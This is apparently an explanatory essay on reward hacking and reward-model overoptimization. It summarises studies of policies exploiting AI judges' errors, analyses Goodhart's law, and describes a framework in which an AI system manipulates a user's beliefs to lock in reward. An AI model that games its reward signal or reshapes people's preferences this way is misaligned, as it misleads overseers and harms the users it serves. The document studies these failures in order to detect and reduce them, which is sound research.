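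*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested whether developers can predict which of an AI judge's flaws a policy will exploit. The best predictor was "exposure", which reflects both how often the judge wrongly accepts a pattern and how readily the policy produces it. Across 24 training runs, exposure separated exploited from unexploited patterns with an AUC of 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the rate of wrong acceptance alone and 0.847 for the policy's tendency to produce the pattern. The judge's accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to which errors would spread, with an AUC of 0.379, which is worse than guessing.

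Selecting outputs by score favours overrated ones even if the model's errors are pure noise. Suppose a response's score is its quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed around zero, with variances of 1 and 0.5. A response that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2 and an expected error of 1. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out across inputs that arrive from outside, but not across responses chosen for their high scores.

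But an overrated response can still be good. In this example, a response that scores 6 has an expected quality of 4, so more optimization keeps helping. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this outcome "benign" and proves that it occurs when quality and error both follow bell curves and quality varies more than error.

The outcome changes if a few errors are very large. Suppose the score equals quality exactly, except that one response in 1,000 gets 10 extra points regardless of its quality. The top 1% of responses by score have an average quality of about 2.4. The top 0.1% are almost all overrated responses, and their average quality is about 0, the same as for responses picked at random.

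El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove more general results of this kind. If quality has an upper limit and errors follow an exponential distribution, average quality stops improving at some point. If very large errors are more common than in an exponential distribution, quality can fall as the score rises. They estimate that, with such errors, selecting less than the top 14% can do harm even when score and quality have a correlation of 0.99. Developers rarely know how common very large errors are in a real reward model, so they usually cannot tell in advance which case applies.

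The best evidence that retraining a reward model changes which flaws a policy exploits comes from Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a language model to reply to counselling patients, using a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. The policy picked up habits that the reward model scored highly. For example, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The researchers then retrained the reward model on the original 30,000 or so pairs plus about 15,000 new ones that marked such habits as worse. A policy trained against the new version exploited it too, mostly in different ways. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on test data, 78.5% and 78.6%.

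This was a limited test of retraining, because the added pairs contained no new human judgments. The preferred response in each pair scored highly on the old reward model and showed none of the listed habits, so any error missing from the list could remain. Retraining on new labels in every round, as Wolf and colleagues did, helped considerably but still left some overoptimization.

Baldo and colleagues had more success with a method built for this kind of shift. Every five training steps, a second language model searched the responses that training was reinforcing for suspicious patterns and wrote penalties for them. After 200 steps, the policy scored 3.80 on a counselling benchmark, compared with 3.37 for a policy trained on the reward model alone.

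Whether quality falls as the score rises depends on two quantities. Let p be the share of responses that an automatic checker accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are actually wrong:

correct responses = p × (1 − q)

If p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 40%, the share of correct responses falls from 54% to 48%. If q rises only to 25%, the share rises to 60%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives the general result that the share falls when the loss from a rising q outweighs the gain from a rising p. This condition can hold at one stage of training and fail at another.

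Experiments have found both patterns. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak AI judge with a panel of stronger ones on medical questions. The whole panel rejected about 39% of the credits that the weak judge newly awarded early in training, and about 64% by the end. Quality by the panel's standard improved much less than the weak judge's scores and then levelled off. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment, the reward score kept rising while the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. In a second experiment, on creative writing, the benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic". The benchmark scores are only estimates of quality.

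Outside drift, like optimization, can raise the reward model's score while quality falls. This can happen when users ask more questions in an area where the reward model overrates every answer. Freezing the policy for a while helps to tell the two causes apart, because if the gap between score and quality keeps growing, something other than further training must be widening it.

A weaker version of the argument still holds after these tests. Methods designed for exogenous drift lose their guarantees when optimization causes the shift, but some may still work.

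### Covariate shift with a known density ratio

One objection is that optimization produces ordinary covariate shift, and an unusually easy case of it, because developers can compute the importance weights directly. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy satisfies:

π_new(y) / π_ref(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this shift "exponential tilting" and connects it to importance weighting, since the ratio equals the importance weight.

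The objection is right about the type of shift, but the correction is difficult because the formula gives the largest weights to the responses with the highest scores. The corrected model therefore depends most on the responses that the policy is most likely to exploit. In the earlier example, a flaw appears in 1% of responses and adds 3 points to the score. When β is 0.5, flawed responses get a weight of about 80 and the others about 0.2, so 10,000 graded responses have an effective sample size of only about 155.

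Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the error of a reward model corrected in this way, and the bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. They note that language models give every response some probability, so the old and new responses always overlap in theory. In practice, a finite dataset may contain no example of a rare flaw.

The ratio is also known only for a policy that already exists. Correcting the reward model changes which policy is best, and so changes the weights needed for the next correction. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their correction does not guarantee that training reaches the best policy.

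### Spammers and other adversaries

Spammers also exploit a model's errors. *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes how they inserted stray punctuation and bogus HTML tags to get past simple filters, and it calls the contest a perpetual "arms race". If spam has always counted as an example of concept drift, then concept drift has always included some optimization against a model.

This objection refutes any claim that reward models are unique. When spammers try to evade a deployed filter, the resulting drift depends on that filter, and a better filter leads them to use different tricks. The important distinction is between drift that depends on the model and drift that does not. Spam can be either, depending on how much the filter influences what spammers send.

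Some practical differences remain. A spammer may learn little more than whether a message got through, while a policy in training receives a numerical score for every response. *"In vivo" spam filtering* suggests that defenders could hide their techniques, but developers cannot hide the reward from a policy they train on it. Developers can, however, stop training whenever they like, while nobody can make spammers stop. Spammers also try to make spam indistinguishable from wanted mail, which can change P(Y|X), whereas a policy can exploit a reward model without changing what the judges think of any response.

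### Optimization that changes the judges

A third objection is that a policy may also change the people who judge its outputs. If a chatbot persuades its users that flattery is helpful, their later labels will favour flattery. The optimized system has then caused a change in P(Y|X), so changed labels are not always a sign of outside drift.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a framework for such cases. They extend the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent's actions earn rewards and change the state of the world. In their version, the person also has a "cognitive state" θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions and determines the reward for each action. The system's actions can change θ:

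reward at t = R(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), as judged by a person in state θ_t

s_t+1 and θ_t+1 both depend on s_t, θ_t and a_t

Here s is the state of the world and a is the system's action. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how θ develops when the system acts with how it would have developed had the system done nothing, which they call the "natural reward evolution". The system influences the person if the two distributions differ. The same kind of comparison separates model-induced drift from exogenous drift.

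In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first showing earns a reward of −100. It also turns him into a believer, so each later showing earns 100. Three showings earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 in total. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

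Using only Bob's initial preferences avoids this outcome if he starts as a non-believer. But if he starts as a believer, the best policy keeps him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Regular retraining may not help, because Bob's new labels would show that he wants more of the same. A reward model could then match his current labels perfectly and still serve him badly by his earlier standards.

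Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find problems with all of them. Some reward influence that people may not want, while others are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. One cautious objective allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might come to have. This could also rule out useful teaching or therapy.

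Their examples show what a system could have an incentive to do, but they do not measure real users. They also expose a gap in the argument, because "quality falls" has a clear meaning only once someone has decided whose preferences count, and at what time. Developers can at least look for the system's influence on its users by collecting some labels from people who have not used it. If only the users' judgments have changed, and the two groups were similar at the start, outside drift is an unlikely explanation.

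### A two-by-two diagnosis

Developers can measure how much of a reward model's decline goes with new labels and how much with the new policy. They collect pairs of responses from the old policy and from the new one, using the same prompts for both. Judges then label all the pairs twice, under the old standard and under the current one. The following illustrative figures show how often an unchanged reward model agrees with the labels:

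| | Old labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy's outputs | 75% | 70% |
| New policy's outputs | 62% | 55% |

Agreement has fallen by 20 percentage points in total, which divides as follows:

changed labels: 75 − 70 = 5 points

new policy: 75 − 62 = 13 points

interaction: 20 − 5 − 13 = 2 points

Because of the interaction, the new labels lower the score by 7 points on the new policy's outputs but only 5 on the old policy's. The policy is the main problem here, so developers should pause training and collect comparisons of its current outputs under the current standard. If the labels had accounted for most of the fall, relabelling the old pairs would have been the better first step.

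*From Approximation to Emergence* uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between a reward model's performance on its training distribution and on the optimized policy's outputs. The 13 points are a gap of this kind, but they do not prove that the policy has exploited errors. If the new policy writes uniformly good responses, the two in each pair may be harder to tell apart. Comparing old responses directly with new ones is a better test. If the reward model predicts that the new response will win 80% of the time and judges choose it only 60% of the time, the model overrates the new policy.

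The cell for new outputs with old labels is the hardest to fill. Developers can fill it if the old standard was a written document or a stored AI grader, but not if it was public opinion, because they can't go back and collect last year's opinions on this year's responses. Without that cell, they can still attribute 5 points to the labels, but they can't divide the other 15 between the policy and the interaction.

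Small interactions also take many labels to detect. With 1,000 separate pairs in each cell, the standard error of the interaction is about 3 points, so an estimate of 2 points could easily be due to chance. About 9,000 pairs per cell would reduce the standard error to 1 point.

The division describes what changed but not what caused it. The policy may have influenced the judges, and an outside change in the labels can enter the policy through retraining. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) analyses the second case. If a temporary shift in the raters' state changes the gap between two responses' scores by Δr, the optimal policy changes their relative odds by a factor of exp(Δr/β). With Δr at 0.2 and β at 0.1, the factor is about 7.4. A small bias in the labels can therefore cause a large change in behaviour, most of which would appear in the table as an effect of the policy.

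### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. According to Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, central banks in the early 1970s looked for measures with a stable relationship to inflation and made them targets, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

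Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms by which a proxy, the measure that stands in for a goal, can fail:

- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. A basketball team chosen by height alone will usually play worse than its height suggests, an example from Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*.
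- Extremal: selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. This happens when the proxy is too simple, like a straight line fitted to part of a curve, or when the process itself works differently at the extremes.
- Causal: acting on the proxy does not affect the goal as the old correlation suggested. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain. Gao and colleagues give a version for reward models, in which informative answers tend to be longer, but making an answer longer does not make it more informative.
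- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the proxy, as spammers do with a filter.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that as optimization gets stronger, the mechanisms tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their fitted curves might not hold for systems that can.

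Exogenous drift could be a fifth mechanism on Manheim and Garrabrant's list. As with the other four, the proxy fails, and a developer who keeps optimizing an outdated reward model gets worse results. Keswani and colleagues cite simulations in which shifting preferences and a fixed reward model led to reward hacking. The list is also open to additions, since it builds on an earlier list of "at least" four mechanisms.

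The case against counting exogenous drift as a Goodhart effect is stronger than the case for it. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization causes the relationship between proxy and goal to collapse, and exogenous drift needs no optimization. If a developer stores a reward model for two years without using it, and its agreement with judges on the same pairs falls from 75% to 70%, the measure has got worse even though nobody optimized for it. Including such cases would also make Goodhart's law misleading in practice, because optimizing less for the measure would not prevent the damage.
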